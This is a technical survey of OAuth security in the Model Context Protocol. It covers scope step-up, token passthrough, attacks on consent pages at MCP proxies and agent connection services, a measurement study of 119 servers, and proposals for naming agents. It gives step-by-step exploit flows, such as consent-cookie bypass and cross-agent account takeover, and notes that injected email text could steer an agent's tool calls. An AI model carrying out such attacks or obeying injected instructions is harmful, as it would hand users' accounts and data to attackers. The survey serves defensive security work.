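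The same revision ties registered credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. An MCP server can list a different authorisation server in its metadata at any time, and a poorly written client might send its existing secret to the new one. After such a change, the client must now register again or, if somebody registered it by hand, should report an error.

Metadata documents are exempt because the same address works at every authorisation server. A client that uses one and proves its identity with a private key has the same `client_id`, and usually the same key, at all of them. This is a condition for the audience-injection attack that the Stuttgart researchers found, so these clients need the correction in RFC 10070.

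The project also deprecated dynamic registration. It still works with authorisation servers that don't support metadata documents, but the project plans to remove it in a future version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's general policy is to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision's six authorisation changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts and mainly make existing trust relationships explicit. The mix-up defence supports that view. Its benefits depend on adoption, and Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that servers built in the protocol's first year probably rely on outdated assumptions.

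### From a 401 to record 212

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out the whole procedure in the July 2026 version. Suppose Maya asks the company's agent for record 212 and it has no token yet. It first calls `hr-mcp.example/mcp` without one, and the server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="hr-mcp.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
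  scope="records.read"
```

MCP then adds these steps to the ordinary code flow:

1. The agent fetches the document named in `resource_metadata`, which lists `login.example` as an authorisation server. If the reply hadn't included the address, the agent would have tried two standard locations on the MCP server.
2. The agent fetches the metadata of `login.example` and checks its `issuer`. It also checks that the metadata lists support for PKCE, and must stop if it doesn't.
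3. The agent selects its `client_id`. It uses the one the company registered in advance. Without one it would try a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and finally ask Maya to enter the details.
4. The agent stores the issuer with the PKCE verifier and opens Maya's browser. The sign-in request includes `resource=hr-mcp.example/mcp` and the scope `records.read`.
5. When the code comes back, the agent compares `iss` with the stored issuer, character by character, before sending the code anywhere.
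6. The agent redeems the code, repeating the `resource` parameter, and receives an access token whose audience is the MCP server.

It can now repeat the call. Leaving out some fields that describe the client, the request looks like this:

```
POST hr-mcp.example/mcp
Authorization: Bearer [Maya's access token]
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_record

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
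  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_record",
    "arguments": {"record": "212"}
  }
}
```

The MCP server checks the token's validity, audience and scope before running the tool. It repeats these checks on every request.

The `Mcp-Name` header lets a gateway in front of the server allow or block a tool without reading the request's body. The server rejects the request if the header and body don't match. The record number is normally sent only in the body, so a gateway that reads just the headers can permit `get_record` but can't decide whether Maya may see record 212. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, servers can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers.

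The July revision also removed sessions, which earlier versions used to link requests. A server that needs to keep a half-finished leave letter between requests now gives the model a handle, such as `draft-8f3k`, which the model passes back as an argument. If possession of the handle were enough to open the draft, the handle would work like one of Hardy's capabilities. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat the handle as proof of identity and recommends storing each draft under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token. This is sensible because the model reads the handle alongside untrusted text, and an injected instruction could make the model reveal the handle to a stranger.

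### Scopes that accumulate

Suppose Maya next asks the agent to correct a phone number in record 212. The tool `update_record` needs the scope `records.write`, which her token lacks, so the server refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="records.write",
  resource_metadata="hr-mcp.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The agent responds with a step-up request, a new authorisation request for more access. It asks for the union of the scopes it requested before and those in the refusal:

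{records.read} ∪ {records.write} = {records.read, records.write}.

WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that replaced its scopes instead of combining them. An agent that could read employee data tried to update an entry. The client obtained a new token for writing, which no longer allowed reading. The next read failed, so the client obtained a token for reading, which no longer allowed writing, and the browser kept opening for another approval.

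In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that servers prevent this by repeating the client's relevant existing scopes in each refusal. Under the July 2026 text, the client is responsible for preventing it, so the server needs to list only the scopes that the current operation requires.

The union rule keeps the agent working, but it weakens least privilege over time. If the agent starts with a set S₀ and later refusals add C₁, C₂ and so on, then after k step-ups it requests

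Sₖ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ.

No step in the procedure removes a scope. Once the agent has corrected one phone number for Maya, its token also allows writing, and a hostile email that arrives later can exploit that access. The personnel system can still restrict the agent to what Maya herself is allowed to do.

Before that first correction, step-up offers some protection. If a stranger's email leads the model to call `update_record`, the refusal may bring up a consent page, and Maya might notice because she asked only for a summary of her messages. But the page shows a scope and an application, not the email that prompted the request. If she has approved the scope before, the authorisation server may not ask her again.

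The union also includes scopes the client *requested*, whether or not the user granted them. If Maya refuses `payslips.read`, a client that follows the rule literally will request it again at the next step-up. *Security Best Practices* advises clients to remember recent failures so they don't keep requesting scopes users have denied.

Even the starting set of scopes can be too broad, because if the first 401 doesn't include a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Least privilege therefore depends partly on how carefully the server's developer writes that list, and the project's guidance describes publishing every possible scope there as a mistake. Under the same guidance, a server may request scopes it expects the client to need soon, but it should not bundle unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts.

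A more cautious client could keep its read-only token for ordinary work and obtain a separate short-lived token for each edit. OAuth also lets a client request fewer scopes when it uses a refresh token. A client could do this without breaking the protocol, because *Security Best Practices* advises servers to accept tokens with reduced scopes and recommends the union but does not require it. The software around the model would have to choose the token, since a model misled by an email could choose the wider one.

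### A separate token for each hop

Maya's token has `hr-mcp.example/mcp` as its audience, but the record is in the personnel system at `hr.example`. The easiest way to write the MCP server would be to have it forward whatever token it received. The project forbids forwarding a token without checking that it was meant for the server, a practice it calls token passthrough.

Some of the reasons also count against forwarding the portal's token, because a service has to accept a token issued for a different audience and the logs may name the wrong application. If the MCP server accepts and passes through tokens issued for the personnel system, a thief with one of those tokens can also use the server to relay requests. The developers of each service may also assume that the other service has validated the token.

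Separate tokens also keep clients from bypassing the MCP server's own controls. The server may limit how many records a client can fetch in an hour, and a client could avoid that limit if it could use its token directly at the personnel system. *Security Best Practices* adds that a server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and that separate tokens make those easier to add.

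Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires an MCP server that calls another service to use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server. The agent presents one token to the MCP server, and the MCP server presents another to the personnel system. If the personnel system follows the same principle when it calls payroll, it needs a third token.

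The rule doesn't require the second token to represent Maya. The MCP server can obtain one for her through token exchange, or send her to sign in with the personnel system's authorisation server. It can also use its own account and still comply:

| What the MCP server presents to the personnel system | Does the ban allow it? | Records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's original token, forwarded | No | 40, if the system ignores the audience and applies Maya's rights |
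| A separate token for Maya | Yes | 40, if the system applies Maya's rights |
| A token for the MCP server's own account | Yes | 10,000, unless the MCP server checks Maya's rights itself |

In the last row, the MCP server is a confused deputy in the original sense, even though every token has the correct audience. A developer who replaces passthrough with a service account, because that is simpler than token exchange, follows the specification but makes the original problem worse.

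### What the specification leaves out

Authorisation remains optional in MCP. Servers reached over the web should follow the specification if they support authorisation. A local server, which runs as a program on the user's computer and exchanges messages with the host directly, should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice may mean a key in a settings file or an environment variable. The server then has all the authority of that key, and MCP's consent step, audience check and step-up procedure don't apply to it.

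The specification also doesn't cover how Maya signs in to the agent, which Model Context Protocol's charter for the group that discusses authorisation leaves to the host application. MCP clients can use OpenID Connect's discovery documents to find an authorisation server, but under the core protocol they send an access token with a tool call, not an ID token. A company that wants one sign-in to cover many MCP servers can use an optional extension. According to Carleton (2026) in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, this extension has been stable since June 2026.

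The text also doesn't define how an MCP server should turn a user's identity into rights in the service behind it. The closest guidance is in *Security Best Practices*, which warns against relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server. The company's own software therefore has to supply the rule that limits Maya to 40 records.

Dhamsania complains that MCP "never standardized how you prove who's calling or what they're allowed to touch". The complaint about proving who's calling is overstated for the later revisions, which define how a remote server obtains and checks a token. Dhamsania is mostly right about permissions, since scopes describe broad permissions and the specification leaves access to individual records to the server. The authorisation group's charter lists on-behalf-of token exchange, access to downstream services, and permissions finer than scopes among its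 remaining work.

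## 2025 and 2026: attacks on the consent step, and a survey of live servers

Audience checks and narrow scopes limit what an application can do after a user approves it. An attacker can also target the approval itself, by getting a server to treat consent for one application as consent for another. The server then becomes a confused deputy when the victim clicks a link, without any prompt injection.

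### One client ID for every agent

Most online services had an authorisation server long before MCP existed, and few of those servers let unknown applications register themselves. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 supported this. Many operators work around the problem with an MCP proxy, a server that registers MCP clients itself and acts as a single client of the existing authorisation server.

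Suppose Maya's company plans shifts with an outside scheduling service and reaches it through a proxy at `rota-mcp.example`. The proxy's operator registered the proxy by hand with the scheduling service under the client ID `mcp-proxy`. The proxy gives each agent that connects its own client ID, but always uses `mcp-proxy` with the scheduling service.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

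- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside authorisation server.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves.
- The outside authorisation server sets a cookie after the first approval, so it can skip the question next time.
- The proxy doesn't ask for the user's consent to each client before sending the user on to the outside server.

With all four in place, the attack runs as follows:

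1. Maya connects the company's agent through the proxy, signs in to the scheduling service and approves access for `mcp-proxy`.
2. The scheduling service sets a cookie in her browser that records the approval.
3. An attacker registers a new client at the proxy, with `evil.example/callback` as its redirect address, and sends Maya a link that starts a sign-in for this client.
4. Maya clicks the link. The proxy redirects her browser to the scheduling service, using the ID `mcp-proxy`.
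5. The scheduling service finds its cookie, skips the consent page and returns an authorisation code to the proxy.
6. The proxy issues a code of its own and sends it, through Maya's browser, to `evil.example/callback`.
7. The attacker redeems that code at the proxy for an access token.
8. The attacker calls the proxy's tools, and the proxy carries out the calls at the scheduling service as Maya.

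The proxy is the deputy. Maya allowed it to use her scheduling account, and it uses that permission for a client she has never heard of. The scheduling service is in the same position as Tymshare's operating system, which checked the compiler's licence but couldn't tell who had chosen the file. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client created the challenge and holds the verifier. The audience check doesn't stop the attack either, because the attacker's token is meant for the proxy.

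### Closing the gaps one at a time

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for every client that registers itself. The proxy keeps a list of the client IDs Maya has approved and checks it before the redirect in step 4. The attacker's client isn't on the list, so Maya sees a page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also stop other sites from embedding this page, or an attacker could hide it under a harmless-looking button and trick her into clicking "approve".

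Exact redirect matching doesn't stop the attack as described, because the attacker registered `evil.example/callback` properly. It matters once the proxy remembers consent, because an attacker could then send Maya a link that has the client ID of an agent she has already approved but a different redirect address. The proxy would find the ID on her list and skip the consent page. With exact matching, the proxy compares the whole redirect address with the registered one and rejects the request if they differ.

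The attacker can still avoid showing Maya the proxy's consent page:

1. The attacker registers a client, opens the consent page in the attacker's own browser and approves it.
2. The proxy replies with a redirect to the scheduling service. The attacker copies this address without following it and sends it to Maya.
3. Maya clicks and arrives directly at the scheduling service, which recognises her cookie and sends a code back to the proxy.
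4. The proxy finds that someone approved the client, and sends its own code to the attacker.

To stop this sequence, the proxy must check that the browser returning from the scheduling service is the one that approved the client. Only after the user clicks "approve" does the proxy store the request's `state` value, in a cookie or a server-side session tied to that browser, and the `state` in the reply must match it. Maya's browser doesn't have the cookie, because the attacker's browser gave the approval, so the proxy refuses to issue a code. If the proxy set the cookie earlier, a link from the attacker could put it in Maya's browser before she approved anything, and the consent page would be useless.

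Obsidian Security found a way around this as well. The proxy doesn't identify Maya, so its cookie is anonymous, and an attacker who can plant a cookie in her browser can make the two values match. Control of any subdomain of the proxy's site may be enough, because subdomains can set cookies for the whole site. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the MCP server of Wix, a website builder, but they only simulated control of a Wix subdomain by changing settings on their own computer. Browsers reject cookies set this way if their names begin with `__Host-`, and the MCP guidance now requires that prefix for consent cookies.

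### Square, and a framework with the same flaw

Square, which processes payments for shops, had an MCP server with its own consent page, but an attacker could approve that page and send the next link to the victim. If the victim had used the server before, one click on that link gave the attacker access to the victim's merchant profile, transaction history and bank account details.

Someone else had reported the flaw before Obsidian Security did. Square responded by restricting the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but the attack still worked with clients registered before the change.

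A second company, which Obsidian Security doesn't name, had no consent page. Its proxy also wrote the client's redirect address into the `state` value without protecting it from changes. An attacker could change the address and send the victim straight to the company's authorisation server, without registering a client. The proxy then gave the attacker a token that worked directly at the company's internal interface, because the proxy forwarded tokens instead of issuing its own.

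Obsidian Security reported its findings in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed the flaws by late September. The MCP project added explicit guidance on 25 November.

Four months later the flaw turned up in FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers. Its proxy component asked for consent but didn't check that the browser returning with a code was the one where the user had consented. GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026) describes a successful test with GitHub as the sign-in provider, and concludes from the source code that the attack would work with any provider that skips the consent page for applications the user has already approved. It doesn't blame the providers, since many have good reasons to skip the page. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10.

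FastMCP 3.2.0 fixed that flaw, but Aikido (2026) reported another in May. In some configurations, versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could reuse a user's earlier approval without asking again, even when another website had sent the browser to the sign-in address. Version 3.3.0 shows the consent page again if the request seems to come from elsewhere. A developer who built on FastMCP and wrote no OAuth code would have inherited both flaws.

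### Services that hold everyone's tokens

Many companies that build agents leave OAuth to a connection service. It signs users in to outside tools such as Dropbox or Outlook, stores the tokens and either supplies them when the agent needs them or makes the calls itself. The agent keeps only an identifier for each connection. A connection should belong to one combination:

connection = (tool, agent, user).

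The OAuth standards assume that one party, the client, does all of this work. They don't define how an agent and a connection service should divide it, so each vendor invented its own method. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, showed that services could mix up any of the three parts of a connection. They found 16 vulnerable instances on seven platforms, two of them Microsoft's:

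| Attack | What the service mixes up | Instances | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | Two users of the same agent | 5 | Check that the user who finishes a sign-in also started it |
| Open redirect | Two users, because of a faulty version of that repair | 2 | Match the final return address exactly |
| Client ID confusion | Two agents | 3 | Register a separate client ID for each agent |
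| Cross-agent account takeover | Two agents' tools | 6 | Give every tool of every agent its own redirect address, and check it |

In session fixation, Maya finishes a sign-in that an attacker started. The connection service can't easily detect this because she is logged in to the agent, not the service. Luo and colleagues recommend redirecting her browser once more, to the agent's site, which can confirm who she is.

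That works in a browser but not for an agent in Slack or Telegram, because a website can open the app but can't easily pass a reply to the agent inside it. For these agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio shows the user a PIN to copy into the chat.

The extra redirect also gives attackers a new address to tamper with. In Microsoft's Power Apps and Power Automate, an attacker could send the final redirect, which contained the authorisation code, to a Microsoft community page where they had planted a script. The researchers used this to steal a test victim's Outlook email.

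Client ID confusion results from the same flaw as in the MCP proxy, a shared client ID. The connection service uses one client ID for all the agents it serves so that developers don't have to register with each tool. After Maya connects Dropbox to her company's agent, Dropbox may therefore skip the consent page when an attacker's agent requests access through the same service.

Cross-agent account takeover resembles the mix-up attack that MCP's issuer check is meant to stop. Luo and colleagues demonstrated it on Copilot Studio, against an agent that only people in the victim's own organisation could sign in to. In Maya's case, it would work like this:

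1. The attacker builds another agent on the same platform and gives it a sign-in address and a token address that the attacker controls.
2. Maya clicks a link that starts a sign-in for the attacker's agent.
3. The attacker's sign-in address redirects her browser to her company's real authorisation server, with the client ID of her company's agent.
4. The authorisation server sends a code to the redirect address that all agents on the platform share.
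5. The platform takes the code to be for the attacker's agent, because that sign-in is the one it has on record, and sends it to the attacker's token address.
6. The attacker uses the code to sign in to the company's agent as Maya.

The attacker then has all the data and tools that the agent offers her. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it.

Separate redirect addresses let the platform detect the switch in step 4, but only if it checks where the code arrives. Würtele and colleagues point out that the code would arrive at the address for the company's agent, while the platform's record of the session would still contain the attacker's. The platform has to compare the two and stop if they differ. Their draft would require both the separate addresses and the comparison, unless the client can use an existing defence against mix-up attacks.

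By the time Luo and colleagues gave their talk, vendors had fixed eight of the 16 instances. Arcade.dev, one of the affected companies, had learned of the problem in April 2025 and later explained why it had rejected some fixes. PKCE and signed requests would only confirm that the attacker's own request had arrived intact. A very short time limit would annoy honest users, and an attacker could still catch someone already chatting online. Separate redirect addresses would protect one company's users from another company's agent, but would not protect two users of the same agent from each other. Arcade decided to check the user's identity during every sign-in, either through an Arcade account or through the developer's own application.

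The problem was much more common than the first count suggested. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vendors vulnerable to session fixation. Eight connection services also had flaws that let one customer's agent attack another customer's users. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, had both kinds of flaw. Amazon added the extra redirect and gave each connector its own address.

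### How the Fudan study chose 119 servers

These cases come from researchers who looked for particular flaws, so they don't show how common the flaws are. A team led by Fudan University in Shanghai tried to measure that in May 2026, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, to find 28,715 addresses that might belong to MCP servers, and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. It got valid answers from 7,973, and a manual check of 100 of those found one that wasn't an MCP server.

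| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% sounds worse than it probably is. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But on one server, which a company had meant for internal use, anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

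The team then narrowed the OAuth group to servers it could test. It kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, since registering by hand at each of the others would have taken too long. From these it removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication after all and seven that answered without any user involvement. Another 573 were untestable: 50 didn't actually support registration, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 316 had strict company access controls. That left

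1,118 − 387 − 32 − 7 − 573 = 119.

The testers connected to each server with the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor and recorded the traffic. Their software could detect some flaws by reading the traffic. To detect others, it altered a request, for instance by inventing a client ID or resending a used code, and checked whether the server rejected it. People reviewed the consent pages manually. The researchers confirmed 325 of the software's 379 alerts. In most of the 54 false alarms, the tool had stopped following redirects before the server made its check.

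### Nine kinds of flaw

All 119 servers had at least one flaw:

| Flaw | What the server does wrong | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Lets anyone register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| Blind client trust | Accepts a client ID that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | Uses PKCE with the agent but not with the service behind it | 12 |
| Nested context pollution | Keeps the agent's redirect address in a `state` value that an attacker can edit | 7 |
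| PKCE downgrade | Accepts a sign-in with no PKCE challenge, or with an unhashed one | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | Doesn't show the user the redirect address | 72 |
| Open redirect | Accepts an address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Weak state | Allows a missing, fixed or predictable `state` | 3 |
| Code replay | Accepts an authorisation code more than once | 6 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the total of 325 that the paper gives, and it doesn't explain the difference.

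The two flaws that involve a second service, layer inconsistency and nested context pollution, can occur only at servers that connect to one. Of the 81 such servers, 40 kept routing information in the `state` value, and seven of those failed to protect it. Of the 28 servers with an open redirect, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 had weaker faults, such as accepting a nonexistent page on the registered site.

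Zhou and colleagues describe three attacks on unnamed servers. On one server, which lets coding assistants read a company's error reports, an attacker could register a client with their own redirect address and send someone a link. If that person approved the request, the server sent the authorization code to the attacker. Unlike the proxy attack on Maya, this one doesn't depend on remembered consent, because the victim consents during the attack.

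Another server, which manages databases, had the same weakness as the unnamed company Obsidian Security described. The attacker obtained a genuine sign-in link, decoded its `state`, changed the redirect address inside and encoded it again. After the victim signed in, the server forwarded the authorization code to the altered address.

The third handles documents in an online workspace. It accepted a changed redirect address and didn't require PKCE, so the attacker made a link with a false address and no challenge, then redeemed the resulting code without a verifier. The redirect flaw was probably enough, because an attacker who writes the whole link can include their own challenge and keep the verifier. The paper therefore seems to overstate the role of the missing PKCE check, which it presents as what made the stolen code usable.

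The researchers received nine CVE IDs, which are catalogue numbers for security flaws. Seven were for malicious registration, one was for the document server, and one was for the open customer database, which had no authentication and so wasn't one of the 119.

### What "every server" means

All 119 tested servers had a flaw, but they make up about 5% of the OAuth servers the team found. They all offered dynamic registration, and the most common flaw by far was a weakness in it. The 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration could not have had that flaw. The selection also left out 316 servers because of their strict access controls, and those may well be better protected in other ways. Servers behind firewalls or content-delivery networks may never have appeared in the search engines.

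One flaw per server is also a low threshold, which most ordinary OAuth providers meet. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of such providers, called OAuch, in which 97 out of 100 left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP servers did worse on PKCE, with downgrades succeeding at 68% of them, compared with 43% of the providers that supported PKCE in the earlier test.

Malicious registration accounts for much of the result. Open registration is more or less meant to let an unknown client register its own address. hi120ki's *Weaponize the MCP* describes the danger as phishing, in which a user sees the real service's sign-in page and approves an application that belongs to an attacker. The same article lists Atlassian and Notion among the companies that offer registration without authentication. An attentive user can still refuse if the consent page shows where the authorization code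 will go.

At 72 of the servers, the page didn't show this. The paper doesn't report how many servers had both flaws, but the smallest possible overlap is

114 + 72 − 119 = 67.

So at least 67 of the 119 servers let a stranger register any address and then hid that address from the person who had to approve it. This is better evidence of a serious problem than the fact that all 119 failed at least one check.

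Even if registration flaws are not counted, at least 102 servers had a PKCE or consent-page flaw, and 81 had the PKCE flaw. However, many entries in the table are missing safeguards rather than completed attacks. To exploit a reusable code or a weak PKCE check, an attacker must first obtain a code. For ethical reasons, the team used its own accounts, stopped before taking over anyone else's, and tested complete attacks only in controlled environments.

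The July 2026 revision of MCP came after the study, but it wouldn't have changed most of these numbers by itself. Servers can still offer dynamic registration, and the new issuer check doesn't protect against a dishonest client. Client ID metadata documents would help more, because they tie each client to a domain. The November 2025 revision introduced these documents, but when Obsidian Security later checked 78 MCP authorisation servers, only three supported them.

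No later study seems to have repeated the Fudan tests. The other surveys mostly count exposed servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 MCP services open to the internet on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May, although its scanners had started only on 24 April and were still finding servers that already existed. Wiz, a security company, reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that nearly all the exposed servers it found still ran the first version of the protocol and didn't use OAuth. Many had built-in credentials for the systems behind them, so an attacker could use those systems without tricking anyone into giving consent.

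## 2025 and 2026: proposals to name the agent and carry identity between organisations

An OAuth consent page names the client application, which may run several agents. Suppose the company's staff application runs one agent for leave letters and another for expenses, both under the client ID `staff-agent`. Maya can't approve one without the other, and an administrator who wants to stop the expenses agent has to block both. Token exchange can put an agent's name in the `act` claim, but RFC 8693 doesn't define how an agent gets that name or whether Maya learns of it when she consents.

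Several proposals made since January 2025 would give each agent its own identity. A separate method, already in use, carries Maya's identity to services that other companies run.

### A delegation that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed that a service should receive three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the ordinary one from OpenID Connect.
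- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token permits that agent to act for that user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, along with the scope and conditions such as an expiry time.

Maya would sign in to her identity provider, register the agent there and sign a delegation token. A vendor could register the agent in the background when creating it. The references would stop the expenses agent from using a delegation Maya signed for the leave-letter agent.

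A description of the agent could also be useful. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose diagnostic agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The agent can't process video, so it skips a specialist's recorded assessment, and the doctor overlooks the caveat in the agent's report. If the portal had received a description of this limit, it could have prompted a person to review the recording.

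In ordinary OAuth, the authorisation server vouches for Maya's consent. Here she signs the permission herself, which is stronger evidence that she gave it. But she would need a signing key, her identity provider would have to register agents, and every service would have to check the new tokens.

South and colleagues also considered how a user such as Maya would set limits on an agent. She could write "help with leave letters, but stay out of disciplinary files", have a language model translate this into formal access rules, and review the rules before they took effect. The paper advises against relying on a model to enforce the sentence directly, because terms such as "sensitive data" are ambiguous and an attacker may trick the model. Formal rules on resources still apply even if the model is tricked. However, Maya has to notice if the translation leaves out a folder, and South and colleagues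 left the reliability of such translations to future work.

### OIDC-A: the agent's description in the ID token

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposed adding the agent's details to the ID token itself. For Maya's agent, the new claims might include:

```
"agent_type": "assistant",
"agent_provider": "agent-maker.example",
"agent_model": "model-7",
"agent_instance_id": "leave-letters-03",
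"delegator_sub": "maya-7291",
"delegation_purpose": "write leave letters"
```

If the agent passes work to another agent, a `delegation_chain` claim can list each step, with the delegator, the recipient, the time and the scopes. A service must check that it trusts every issuer in the chain, that the recipient in each step is the delegator in the next, and that no step adds scopes:

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ.

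The service also applies its own policy to the whole chain. Payroll could therefore refuse a request because a particular agent appeared early in the chain, which RFC 8693 forbids. But the steps don't have to be signed separately, so payroll may have to trust the last issuer's record of all the earlier steps.

OIDC-A also blurs the distinction between ID tokens and access tokens. OpenID Connect addresses the ID token only to the client, but OIDC-A puts a scope in it and calls for resource servers to check the claims too.

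Adopting the OIDC-A proposal would take work from agent makers, identity providers and services. Identity providers would need new settings and new endpoints, one to verify evidence about the software an agent runs and another to list the agent's capabilities. OIDC-A had one author, although its full title includes "1.0" and the word "standard". A month after OIDC-A appeared, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, still listed it as a proposal.

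### The agent's name on the consent page

Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft submitted to the IETF in May 2025, asks for a smaller change. It adds a parameter called `requested_agent` to the authorisation-code flow:

1. The staff application sends Maya's browser to the authorisation server with `requested_agent=leave-letters`.
2. The server checks that it recognises the agent. Its consent page should show the application, the agent and the scopes.
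3. Maya approves, and the server ties the authorisation code to her, the application and the agent.
4. The application redeems the code, adding the PKCE verifier and a token that identifies the agent.
5. The server checks that this is the agent Maya approved, and issues an access token that names all three parties.

The access token would contain:

```
"sub": "maya-7291",
"azp": "staff-agent",
"act": {
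  "sub": "leave-letters"
}
```

The company could now cut off the leave-letter agent without affecting the expenses agent. Maya could also withdraw her consent for one agent and keep it for the other.

The stated aim includes "explicit user consent", but the draft makes the consent page optional (the authorisation server "MAY" display it). A server could comply with the draft and still issue the token without showing Maya the agent's name.

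The authorisation server and the application would need new code, while services could keep accepting ordinary access tokens and could read `act` to apply separate rules to each agent. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation cited the draft as a model for delegation. In later versions, Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) renamed the parameter `requested_actor`. They last revised the draft on 25 August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026 without becoming a working-group document.

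*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) describes how to identify the agent and obtain consent without defining new token claims. Both are individual drafts, and they expire in January and March 2027 respectively.

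### Maya's identity at another company

The scheduling service that Maya's company uses belongs to another business and has its own authorisation server, `login.rota.example`. Suppose Maya can already sign in to the service through her company's identity provider, `login.example`, using single sign-on. To let the agent use the service, she would normally still have to approve access at `login.rota.example`, and her company's identity provider would have no record of that connection.

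Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a way for the identity provider to arrange the connection. The grant, known as ID-JAG, works like this:

1. Maya signs in to the agent through `login.example`, and the agent receives her ID token.
2. The agent sends the ID token back to `login.example` and asks for an assertion addressed to `login.rota.example`.
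3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this agent. It then applies the administrator's policy on whether the agent may use the scheduling service for Maya, and with which scopes.
4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider returns the ID-JAG, a signed statement about Maya and the access it has approved.
5. The agent presents the ID-JAG to `login.rota.example` and authenticates with the credentials it has there.
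6. The scheduling company's server checks the assertion, finds Maya's account and applies its own policy. It then issues an access token.
7. The agent calls the scheduling service with that token.

The request in step 2 uses token exchange:

```
POST login.example/token

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
audience=login.rota.example
resource=api.rota.example
scope=shifts.read
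subject_token=[Maya's ID token]
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
```

The agent also proves its own identity. Decoded, the assertion it receives might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "maya-7291",
  "aud": "login.rota.example",
  "client_id": "rota-client-58",
  "resource": "api.rota.example",
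  "scope": "shifts.read",
  "email": "maya@company.example",
  "jti": "5c20e9",
  "iat": 1796635000,
  "exp": 1796635300
}
```

The ID token goes only to the agent and back to its issuer, so no outside service has to accept a token meant for someone else. The assertion's `client_id` identifies the agent's registration at the scheduling company, which may differ from the one at its home organisation. The receiving server must refuse the assertion if another client steals it and presents it under its own `client_id`. The assertion's audience must contain only the receiving server's issuer identifier, which guards against audience injection, the kind of attack the Stuttgart researchers found.

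The scheduling company still controls its own tokens. It can grant fewer scopes than those listed in the assertion, or reject the request. If it passes work to a third company, it can't reuse the assertion there, because each authorisation server needs its own assertion.

The grant helps Maya's employer withdraw access, though not instantly. Parecki and colleagues advise the scheduling company not to issue a refresh token, so the agent eventually has to return to `login.example`. In the draft's examples, an assertion lasts 300 seconds and an access token 86,400. Suppose the company disables the agent just after issuing an assertion, and the agent redeems it at the last moment. The agent could then keep its access for up to

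300 + 86,400 = 86,700 seconds,

or about 24 hours and five minutes, unless the scheduling company revokes the token sooner. South recommends the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets an identity provider notify other services of a revocation almost immediately.

ID-JAG doesn't yet fully specify how to name the agent. The agent may send an `actor_token` in step 2, and the assertion may contain `act`, but the draft leaves the rules for both to later extensions. It warns that a client could pair Maya's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate that agent's authority. Without those rules, the scheduling company can identify the staff application but may have no reliable way to tell the application's two agents apart.

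The proposals differ most in what they ask of the user:

| Proposal | What Maya approves | What the tokens identify | Who must adopt it | Status |
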